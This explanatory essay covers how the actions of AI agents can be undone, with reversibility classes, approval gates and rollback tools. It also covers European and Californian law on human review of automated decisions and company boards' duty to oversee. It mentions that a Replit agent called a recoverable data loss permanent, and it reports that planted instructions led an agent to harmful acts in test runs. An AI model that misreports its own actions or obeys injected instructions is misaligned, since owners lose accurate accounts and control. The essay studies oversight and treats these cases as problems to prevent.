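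Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback now leaves databases unchanged unless the user also selects the test database, and that the live database must be restored separately to a chosen time. This separation is useful because customers may have placed orders after the saved point, and a full restoration would erase them. But if customer records are missing from the live database, an owner who only uses the rollback button will recover the earlier code and not the records.

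### Snapshots, logs and sagas

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment. Replit's checkpoints, for example, include the project's files, settings, database contents and conversation with the agent. Restoring a snapshot is quick, but it discards every change made since the snapshot was taken. If the software took a snapshot at noon and the agent made its mistake at four, restoring it also erases four hours of good work.

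A log records each change in order. Software can start from the noon snapshot and replay the log up to the last change before the mistake. It can also use a log to resume an interrupted job. In an example from AI Engineer, a conference for developers, a program charges a customer and then fails to send the receipt. When it restarts, the program finds the charge in its log, skips that step and tries the receipt again. If the charge went through but its log entry was lost, the program will charge the customer twice, unless the payment company recognises the repeated request. Developers usually make this possible by giving each request a unique number.

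Snapshots and logs restore data that the owner controls. They cannot cancel an order at a supplier, and for this developers use sagas, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and pairs each with a compensating action, C₁, C₂, C₃. If T₃ fails, the software carries out

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

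Suppose an agent is arranging a launch party for the bicycle shop. It books a hall and orders food for delivery there, but then can't find a band, and the owner doesn't want a party without one. The software cancels the food first and then the hall. It works backwards because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If it released the hall first, the food would still be due for delivery to a hall the shop no longer had.

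The result is acceptable but not identical to the starting point, since the hall may keep a deposit. Someone also has to write the compensating actions in advance, and these can fail, for example if the caterer does not answer. While the saga is running, other people can see its unfinished results and act on them, for example by buying a train ticket to a party that is later cancelled.

### Five classes and an approval gate

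If an agent could tell beforehand which actions are hard to undo, it could pause before those and carry on with the rest. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for this purpose. Waghmare and Sufi both work at Two Much Labs in Singapore, and they test their own software.

| Class | Can anyone undo the act? | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act |
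| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further act leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No | Never act alone |

An action qualifies as R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. Changing a private file that has a saved copy can qualify, but publishing a web page for ten minutes cannot.

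When an agent proposes to use a tool, the classifier program looks up the tool's class in a registry. It then checks the details of the request against a list of rules, which might lower the class of a file edit if the agent has asked only for a preview. If a request has several effects, it gets the class of the most serious one. A tool missing from the registry normally counts as R4. This stage uses no language model, so an agent cannot get a lower class by persuasion.

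An approval gate then applies the owner's policy. By default, it requires a person's approval for R2, R3 and R4 acts and keeps the owner's existing permissions for R0 and R1. An owner can lower some acts to R1 by arranging a backup, which the software must confirm before the agent acts. Backing up a file does not lower the class of a payment or a disclosure. The gate also accounts for the agent's earlier actions in a session. Once the agent has read data, any request that could send information out counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. This can include opening a web page, because the address can carry data.

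The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 333 have the rating R0, which means they change nothing. Of the other 203, 115 have the rating R4, which means their actions cannot be undone, so an agent with a typical set of tools would fairly often reach an action it cannot undo.

Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of the classifier's rules, and all gave the expected class. They derived the expected answers from the same rules, so this shows only that the program applies the rules correctly, not that the rules are right. To review the registry's labels, Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. He agreed with the registry on 75 and chose a more serious class for 67. The disagreement was widest over R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking.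 The sample included all 31 tools that the registry rates R1, but he gave that rating to only two tools. Neither set of ratings is independent.

They also applied the gate to records of 2,158 earlier runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained planted instructions meant to mislead the agent. They could identify the harmful act in 29 of the runs where the attack succeeded. The gate would have required a person's approval for all 29 acts, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have required it for 18. The other 11 were covered only because the gate treats web visits as a way for data to leak. The records do not show how the person would have answered, or what the agent would have tried after a refusal.

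### A classification with four classes

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) also sorts actions into four classes, but for a different purpose: changing an agent's instructions while it works. Its idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, like R0, and its reversible actions have an exact inverse, like R1. Its compensable and irreversible actions roughly match R2 and R4. It has no equivalent of R3, so an action that takes a week of phone calls to repair must be classed as either compensable or irreversible.

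The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class a message to outsiders as R4, because the recipient has read it. Either can be right, depending on what the message contains. A correction is adequate for a wrong delivery date but doesn't undo the disclosure of a salary list to a supplier. A registry that classifies actions by tool name will put both messages in the same class.

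Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent's reversibility limits its flexibility. If an agent has already made a non-refundable booking, a better model cannot recover the money. Their proof follows almost directly from the definitions of the classes, but in practice it means that an owner who wants to be able to change course should look at the agent's tools and contracts before paying for a more capable agent.

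They also propose a rule for handling a new instruction. The software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible act that conflicts with the instruction, returns to the point just before it, compensates for what followed and lets the agent continue from there. In 1,008 simulated runs with DeepSeek-V3, this gave results about as good as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps.

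### Returning an agent to an earlier point

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentRewind*, software that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work. Each time the agent makes a decision, the software saves the agent's context (the text it is working from) and the files in its workspace. When the agent judges that it can make no further progress, it reads a list of these checkpoints, picks one and writes a short note on what it has learned. The software restores the files and the context to that point, adds the note and lets the agent try again.

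Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every attempt, a program reported the first failed requirement to the agent, and a run ended when the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 62.2% when they carried on without it. In a separate comparison, the team continued each of 50 failed runs from the same point, once with AgentRewind and once without it. The success rates were 30% and 8%, respectively.

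One task shows the advantage of undoing a mistake without losing earlier work. An agent had to repair a software library and list a set of images, including six files deliberately damaged for testing. It ran the listing program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid ones. The agent that carried on made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Another agent restarted 26 times. Each restart recovered the original files but erased its finished repairs, and it never met every requirement in one attempt. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the listing program, kept the repairs and used the right setting.

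All three parts of the method matter. The success rate fell to 65.9% when the software did not restore the context, to 51.2% without the note, and to 43.9% when the software did not restore the files. In that last case, the agent remembered an earlier state while working in a later one, and it did worse than agents with no rewinding, which succeeded 62.2% of the time.

The size of the gain depends on the test. Zhuang and colleagues designed the 82 tasks themselves, around operations that ordinary tools cannot undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test built by other researchers, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In both tests, a program checked the work and reported failures. A shop manager's agent has no such program to detect a bad hire.

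AgentRewind also restores only the workspace files. If the agent emailed an order to a supplier after the checkpoint, the supplier still has the order, but the agent's restored context no longer includes it. Unless the agent mentioned the order in the note, it may order the same goods again. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict what the agent may repeat after a restoration.

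Software that can undo an agent's actions is uncommon. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any form of rollback. Those 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory or repair a half-finished task. Undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a completed payment, is rarer still. Ding and colleagues do not claim to have covered the whole field, but the gap is large enough that a business should not assume its agent software can undo its actions.

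### Reversing a building project on day 3 and day 10

Suppose an AI agent manages the construction of a small warehouse. On day 1 it orders $200,000 of steel and then hires a crew. The supplier charges 10% of the price for cancelling in the first week and 60% afterwards. Dismissing the crew costs $24,000. On day 8 the crew pours an $80,000 foundation, which would cost another $30,000 to remove. The owner then discovers that the agent chose the wrong plot. The table shows the cost in dollars of reversing everything.

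| | Day 3 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the steel | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Dismissing the crew | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Foundation, already poured | 0 | 80,000 |
| Removing the foundation | 0 | 30,000 |
| Total | 44,000 | 254,000 |

The seven-day delay costs 210,000 dollars. The whole increase comes on day 8, when the higher fee starts and the crew pours the concrete, so the average of 30,000 a day is misleading. An owner who discovers the mistake on day 7 pays the same 44,000 as one who discovers it on day 3. The owner could therefore leave the agent alone for most of the week and inspect the plan thoroughly on day 7, if somebody has listed the dates when reversal becomes more expensive.

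A snapshot would be little help here. Restoring the project's files on day 10 would give the agent a plan in which it had not yet ordered any steel, but the supplier would still be preparing the delivery.

The five classes would help more, but they omit the cost of reversal. The steel order is compensable on both days, although the fee is six times higher on day 10. Suppose the owner lets the agent make compensable commitments without asking as long as reversing them all would cost no more than 50,000 dollars. The agent is within that limit on day 1, but on day 8 the steel fee alone exceeds it. Waghmare and Sufi's registry can record a time limit for undoing an action, but their gate makes its decision when the agent proposes an action, so a later rise in the fee doesn't trigger it. The owner would need another program that recalculates the cost of reversal every day and raises an alarm before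 a deadline.

The software should also choose the order in which it undoes actions based on deadlines and which jobs need which people, rather than always reversing the original order as a saga does. The agent hired the crew after ordering the steel, so a saga would dismiss the crew first. If the owner finds the mistake on the afternoon of day 7 and talks with the crew last until the next morning, the steel fee will rise by 100,000 dollars in the meantime. If the owner finds it on day 10, the crew has to stay long enough to break up the foundation.

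Zhai and colleagues' rule has a related weakness. Suppose the plot was right after all, but on day 3 the owner decides to build in timber. Only the steel order conflicts with the new instruction. Software following the rule returns to the point before that order and compensates for everything done since, so it also dismisses the crew, at a total cost of 44,000 dollars. Cancelling just the steel would cost 20,000 dollars and keep the crew. The proof that their rule is the cheapest compares only points to return to, and omits the option of undoing a single act while keeping the later ones.

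### Why an undo can fail

The most common obstacle to undoing an agent's action is probably that other people have kept working since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then simulated a colleague's edit to another paragraph. Every time, restoring the saved file removed the colleague's work along with the agent's mistake. A more careful method compared the saved version, the agent's version and the current one. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's if they were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person if both had changed the same line.

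In tests with Git, a program that tracks versions of code, the agent saved a change and then a colleague saved another. The command to undo the latest change removed the colleague's and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had later added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so the recovery would have passed a check that only compared the two states. A check also has to confirm that later work by others is still there. Circumstances can change as well as data, as Knight Capital's technicians found when they restored old code while new orders kept arriving.

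Information is harder to take back because people and programs copy it. People who read a message still remember it after it is deleted. Ding and colleagues point out that deleting an item from an agent's memory often leaves it in summaries the agent wrote earlier. If a job applicant asks the bicycle shop to delete a medical detail, the agent may delete the email but keep "cannot lift heavy bikes" in its notes on candidates. Restoring an old snapshot could also bring back the email.

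People also rely on decisions before anyone reverses them, like the mechanic who gave up another job for the bicycle shop. Dismissing the building crew costs the owner 24,000 dollars, but the workers may lose much more. Neither classification requires the crew to agree to a compensating action. Zhai and colleagues require the action to produce a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi require one that is acceptable to whoever the agent is acting for. Robodebt's refunds similarly returned people's money but did not make up for the years they had spent without it.

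Finally, the label may be wrong. The registry rates saving a change in Git as restorable, but Waghmare and Sufi found that when someone is halfway through combining two versions, the recommended undo loses the record of the unfinished work. No single class was correct for closing a browser tab. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box when the tester reopened the tab, Safari did not, and all three lost unsaved text in a formatted editor. An agent that closes a tab with a half-written tender in it would need to know which browser and kind of editor it is using.

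A label that is too lenient lets an agent do damage without asking first, but one that is too strict can also cause harm. Replit's agent described a recoverable loss as permanent, and an owner who believes that gives up on data that is still there. Businesses can test both kinds of label with practice runs, such as deleting a copy of the customer database, restoring it and timing how long that takes.

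### Whether approval would stop useful work

Many useful acts are irreversible, including most messages to customers and suppliers, so asking the owner to approve each one could use up the time they meant to save. Waghmare and Sufi's records partly support this objection. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the agent used its tools 8,761 times, and their gate would have required approval for 1,904 of those uses, about 22%. The agent completed its task in 770 of the runs, but only 119 of these would have finished without an approval request. The classes did not reduce the burden either, since the simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have required approval 1,895 times, nine fewer.

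An owner who approves nothing now would therefore notice the difference, while hardly anything would change for one who already approves every change. If each request takes two minutes to review, the gate takes about three minutes of a person's time per run. The delay could be a bigger problem, because an agent that asks for approval at midnight may not get an answer until eight in the morning.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried having a second AI model check each action and reject those it considered unsafe. With GPT-5.4, this did markedly worse than letting the agent continue unchecked. People might judge better than that model did, but the result shows that frequent review can reduce the amount of work an agent completes, not only delay it.

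However, whether an act is irreversible and whether it is serious are separate matters, as Waghmare and Sufi themselves stress. A typing error in a message to a supplier is irreversible and almost harmless. Asking is worthwhile when

chance of a mistake × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss avoided > cost of asking

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its mistakes. If a bad email to a supplier costs 50 dollars, reviewing it is worth 50 cents, less than the reviewer's time. Reviewing the building plan on day 7 could avoid a loss of 210,000 dollars, so it is worth 2,100 dollars, enough to pay an engineer for several hours. These probabilities are invented, and an owner will rarely know the real ones well, but the gap between 50 cents and 2,100 dollars is too wide for the exact figures to matter.

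The owner can also reduce the number of acts that need approval. Backups help little with this. In the recorded runs, saving files beforehand removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests, because most concerned other kinds of acts. A list of approved suppliers would let the agent send routine orders without asking, and a budget for compensable acts would cover small bookings. Software can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, while they are still easy to withdraw. Zhai and colleagues suggest adding cancellation functions to the agent's tools and putting irreversible steps as late in the plan as possible. On the building site, the owner could pay the steel supplier for a longer cancellation period, or have the agent postpone the concrete until a surveyor has confirmed the plot.

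These exemptions need a limit on total harm as well as on the harm from each act. One mistaken email may do only 50 dollars of harm, but the same mistake sent to 5,000 customers does 250,000 dollars' worth. The gate should therefore require a person to approve the whole mailing as a single act.

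## European and Californian law on human review of automated management

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a human review process at Uber that looked adequate on paper. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work through its app. The drivers relied on Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Uber replied that its staff had made the final decisions, so the court had to examine what those staff had done.

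### Two reviewers in Kraków

*Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then decided whether to close the account. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information. The team worked in Kraków, Poland, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that both employees had to agree before Uber could close an account.

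A lower court had accepted Uber's explanation of this process as proof of meaningful human intervention. The appeal court looked for evidence that the reviewers had influenced the outcome and found none for three of the four drivers. It saw no sign that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber also had no examples or figures showing that conversations with drivers had ever determined whether it closed an account. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, quotes the appeal court's conclusion that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

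The court decided differently about the fourth driver, because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. An interview can give the reviewer facts that the software lacks, although it does not prove that an accusation is true. If the software flags a long detour, for example, the driver may explain that the police had closed the road. Two reviewers who read only the software's file will not learn this, even if they study it carefully.

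The drivers had also asked how the automated decisions worked. Uber refused to explain, saying this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court ruled that trade secrets did not justify a complete refusal. In October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April decision, plus €4,000 for each further day.

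The scope of this right to information is still uncertain. Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, notes a dispute over whether it covers every automated decision or only those that fall under Article 22. On the narrower reading, a company that adds a human reviewer might avoid both the ban on automated decisions and the duty to explain them. This gives courts another reason to check that the reviewer actually reviews the decisions.

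### Suspending first and reviewing later

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions that it found were made without any human involvement. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

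Uber plans to appeal, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company denies ever automating permanent removals and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

Uber can restore a suspended account in minutes, but the driver still loses the fares missed in the meantime. Even a perfect human review cannot prevent that loss if it takes place only after the suspension. The fine does not compensate the drivers either, and a Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. The French complaint that led to the fine dates from 2020, so the drivers waited six years for the regulator's decision.

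A newer lawsuit could extend Article 22 to much smaller decisions. WIE International, a foundation, claims that Uber breaks the law by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides. No court has yet accepted this claim. If one does, Uber might have to assign people to set the pay rules, check samples and correct a driver's pay after a complaint, because a person could not realistically approve every fare, just as Knight Capital's staff could not have approved every trade.

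### The Platform Work Directive

In October 2024 the EU adopted Directive 2024/2831, which sets stricter rules for companies that organise work through apps and websites. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on how Germany is implementing it, says the directive aims to protect more than 28 million people. Its rules on automated decisions cover self-employed workers as well as employees.

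Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. This goes further than a right to complain afterwards, and it would apply to the temporary suspensions that Uber regards as minor.

The company must give written reasons for such a decision, for refusing to pay for work, or for changing someone's contractual status, no later than the day the decision takes effect. It must also provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the company has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible.

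Suppose a courier company wrongly closes a courier's account on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 3 March. The company has until 17 March to reply. It can then reopen the account, but it cannot restore the working days the courier has lost since 1 March, so compensation matters even when the mistake is easy to correct.

The directive also requires that the people who oversee the system have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it bars the company from dismissing or punishing them for doing so. At least every two years, the company must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, with the involvement of their representatives. Such an evaluation might reveal a problem that looks like bad luck in a single case, such as repeated suspensions of drivers who work near an airport.

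EU states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, undated but written before the deadline, reported that Hungary had not taken any steps. Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) surveyed countries' progress in April, and Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* still asked how states would choose to implement the directive. None of these accounts shows which states met the deadline.

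The difference matters to workers because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a state has put it into national law. A driver in a country that missed the deadline can still use the GDPR, which applies directly, but they may have to argue, as the four Uber drivers did, about whether a reviewer was really involved.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The directive does not cover ordinary employers such as Andon Café. For them, the EU's AI Act will add to the GDPR's requirements. The Act classes many uses of AI in employment as high-risk, including choosing applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring performance. Allocating tasks is also high-risk if the system bases its allocation on a worker's behaviour or personal traits.

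Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Developers are also expected to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A separate article requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

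Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but it does not require a person to make every dismissal decision. A manager with a well-designed stop button and a clear screen could still let every recommendation through. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive, by contrast, limit what a company may decide without a person.

Employers were due to comply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the duties for employment systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, workers outside app-based platforms have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law.

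### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, including software that uses statistical modelling or data analytics rather than AI. Software that scores attendance could therefore be covered, but a plain database of clock-in times is not.

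The law bans employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output for the decision if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. The notice must name a contact person. Employees may also request a description of their own data that the system used. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier draft of the bill would have given them a copy of the last 12 months of that data. A description is harder to check than a copy because the employer decides how to summarise the records.

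If the law had been in force in August 2026, Andon Labs would probably have had to decide whether it was relying "primarily" on Luna's recommendation to dismiss a shop employee. The statute does not define the word, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. An employer might avoid the notice by saying the software was only one of several influences. But once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a reason to keep records of what their reviewers read and when they disagreed with the software.

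Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and independent contractors as well as employees. SB 947 therefore does not protect a Californian driver who works as a contractor, whereas a self-employed driver in Europe can use the Platform Work Directive. SB 947 also excludes applicants rejected by an AI manager, some defence and aviation work, and workplaces whose union agreement explicitly waives the law and offers its own protection.

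Lawmakers removed a worker's direct right to sue for damages before they passed the bill, although GovBuddy's summary still lists that right. The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief. Public prosecutors can ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and legal costs. Employees may try to bring claims under another Californian law, which lets them enforce the labour code on the state's behalf, but nobody has yet tested this.

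The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that dismissed 100 people without review would owe $50,000, which might be less than the cost of careful reviews. Punitive damages are also possible, so skipping the reviews could still end up costing the employer more. For the employee, speed may matter more than the size of the penalty. Temporary relief could keep someone in a job during an investigation, but the employer doesn't have to send its notice until it announces the decision, so the employee may already be out of work by the time they complain.

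### Checking a record against itself

SB 947 lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the recommendation. Suppose a shop's time clock runs 20 minutes fast. Every morning it records a punctual employee as late, and after a month the software recommends dismissal. The reviewer opens the clock records, counts 20 late arrivals and confirms the recommendation. This is corroboration under the statute, but the reviewer has relied on the same faulty clock as the software.

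Talking to the employee or a colleague would probably reveal the mistake. The statute lists witness interviews as evidence a reviewer may use, but does not require them. The table compares what each law requires of a reviewer.

| Law | Competence and authority | Evidence beyond the system's data | Checks on whether review works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as applied to Uber | Real influence on the decision | Contact with the driver counted as strong evidence | The court looked for examples and figures |
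| Platform Work Directive | Training, authority to override, protection from punishment | Not specified | Evaluation of the decisions' effects every two years |
| AI Act | Training and authority, with a system designed for intervention | Not specified | No required rate of errors caught |
| SB 947 | No required training, but a negative finding blocks use of the output | Optional | None specified |

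None of the four requires an employer to measure how often its reviewers catch wrong recommendations, so an employer with a sound procedure and trained staff may still not know whether the review protects anyone.

### Why people approve bad recommendations

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial control rooms and similar workplaces. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the operators' attention and skills fade, as they could in an AI-controlled cooling plant, and the failures they have to handle are often the hardest cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training.

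She also thought it was difficult to check a machine that was installed because it decides better or faster than a person. A human reviewer often cannot reproduce its reasoning in time, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A false fraud report about a driver may look acceptable because the software flagged behaviour that resembles fraud.

A software supplier's accuracy figure can make this worse. Suppose a platform has 100,000 honest drivers and 500 who commit fraud. Its software correctly clears 99% of the honest drivers and catches 90% of the fraudulent ones. It therefore flags 1,000 honest drivers and 450 fraudulent ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged drivers are honest. A reviewer who has heard that the software is "99% accurate" may assume that nearly every flagged driver is guilty. If the reviewer clears half of the flagged honest drivers, the other 500 still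 lose their accounts.

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), goes further than Bainbridge. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that requiring review can be harmful because it makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use. Officials can then blame the reviewer when the system fails. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives could then accept or reject the plan.

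The cancellation of US humanities grants fits both parts of his criticism. People approved the list, and government lawyers later tried to blame ChatGPT for any discrimination in it. Uber's argument about its risk team satisfied the first court. But cases reach the courts and newspapers because something has gone wrong. When a manager rejects a bad recommendation, the affected employee will probably never hear of it, so how often reviewers fail cannot be judged from these cases.

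Green's argument is also stronger against using human review to justify adopting a system than against review itself. Even a reviewer who misses most errors prevents some harm, as long as the employer does not choose a worse system because it expects the reviewer to catch mistakes. Workers also need someone who can hear their explanation and change the decision, so abolishing an imperfect review without replacing it would leave them worse off.

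### What makes a review better

Defenders of human review reply that it fails because employers do it badly. They propose training, smaller workloads, independent information and real authority to refuse. The cases support these remedies to different degrees.

The evidence that training reviewers helps is only indirect. Inexperience may have contributed to the mistaken humanities cancellations, but the badly worded question to ChatGPT may have too. Training on the software's typical mistakes should help more than a general warning about automation bias. A fraud reviewer, for example, could practise on real cases in which a road closure or a faulty phone had made an honest driver look suspicious.

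Limiting workloads gives reviewers time to follow the procedure. If software flags 60 workers a day and a proper review, including a phone call, takes 45 minutes, the employer needs 45 hours of review a day, or six reviewers working seven and a half hours each. A single reviewer would have seven and a half minutes per case and would probably skip the call. An employer that allows less time than the procedure takes can expect its reviewers not to follow it. Extra time does not guarantee care, however, since the two people in Kraków may have had plenty of it.

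The evidence is strongest for independent information. The fourth Uber driver's case differed from the others only in having an interview. One case is weak evidence, but the reference check at Andon Market and the price checks in Project Vend worked in the same way. Those checks corrected software rather than human reviewers.

The order in which reviewers see information may matter too. A reviewer who first reads "fraud, 94% likely" will tend to look for facts that fit. An employer could first show the reviewer the trip records and the driver's explanation, ask for a provisional judgement, and then show the software's answer. This takes longer, but it creates a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing that answer. Even if the two always agree, the record is better evidence of independent judgement than a signature under a recommendation.

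Reviewers need the authority to refuse, but having it does not ensure that they will use it. Australia's home-care assessors do not have this authority. The head of the US humanities agency did, but still deferred to DOGE. The Platform Work Directive bans punishing reviewers, which addresses one reason reviewers defer. An employer could undermine the ban without dismissing anyone, for example by promoting the reviewers who clear the most cases.

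An employer can test whether these measures work by planting known errors. If reviewers catch only 12 of 40 planted false fraud reports, the employer knows that the procedure needs changing, which the number of approvals alone would not show. Reviewers who know about the test may be more careful, so the result could be too favourable unless the employer runs the test regularly and mixes the planted cases into ordinary work.

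Appeals can reveal errors that even a careful reviewer would miss, because workers often know facts that are not on file. But many people will not appeal, especially if they need to find other work immediately. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, tribunals helped only those who brought a case. An employer that loses an appeal could search for others flagged by the same rule and reopen their cases. The Platform Work Directive comes close to this by requiring companies to take steps to prevent similar decisions in future, including changing the system or stopping its use.

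## Company boards and Albania's AI minister: who answers for an agent

A human reviewer sees one dismissal or fraud report at a time, so somebody above the reviewer has to decide how much authority an agent gets and find out when it misuses that authority. In a company, this is the board of directors' job. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, and legal responsibility for it fell to Rama.

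### What a Delaware board can hand over

Many large American companies, including Boeing, are incorporated in Delaware, so its law governs their directors' duties. Under the state's corporation statute, the board either manages the business or directs the people who do. It can let a chief executive choose suppliers, hire staff and sign leases, and the chief executive can use software for much of this work. The board must make a few decisions itself, such as approving a merger agreement before stockholders vote on it. Directors must be natural persons, so an AI agent cannot hold a board seat.

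A board that delegates still has a duty to oversee, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware case. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes two ways directors can breach it. They may completely fail to set up a system for reporting a central risk, or they may have a system and deliberately ignore a warning. The duty does not require the system to catch every problem, or the directors to make good decisions about what it reports.

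### Listeria at an ice-cream company

In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. The directors apparently did not receive these reports, as the minutes of that year's board meetings never mentioned them. Jack Marchand, a stockholder, learned this by inspecting the company's records and then sued the directors.

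The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated it in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a unanimous opinion by Chief Justice Strine (2019). The directors had argued that Blue Bell followed food-safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine answered that neither fact showed the board had its own way of learning about food safety. Food safety was what Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) calls a "mission critical" issue for a company that sells only ice cream.

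A board could repeat Blue Bell's mistake with an AI shop manager by reading the sales figures every month and never asking whether the agent was breaking employment law.

### What Boeing's directors did not hear

The Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner. Because the court was only deciding whether the case could proceed, Zurn took the facts from the stockholders' complaint and the documents attached to it.

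In August 2011 the board approved the aircraft, an older model with larger engines. It gave the chief executive, James McNerney, authority to settle the final specifications, build the planes and deliver them without further board approval. Three people who attended said no director asked whether the larger engines would affect safety.

The engines tended to push the plane's nose up, so Boeing added software to push it back down. In its final form, the software relied on a single sensor of a type known to give false readings. Boeing's analysts found that a false activation could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to identify it and respond. They assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, so the safety of the override depended on an estimate that later proved far too optimistic.

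Boeing's board had five committees, and none was responsible for the safety of its aircraft. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the start of the plane's development until regulators grounded it. Managers' regular reports concentrated on production and finance. An internal body collected safety concerns but had no way of reporting to the directors. In the summer of 2018 an engineer at the factory told his managers that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. Neither his warning nor similar ones from other employees reached the board.

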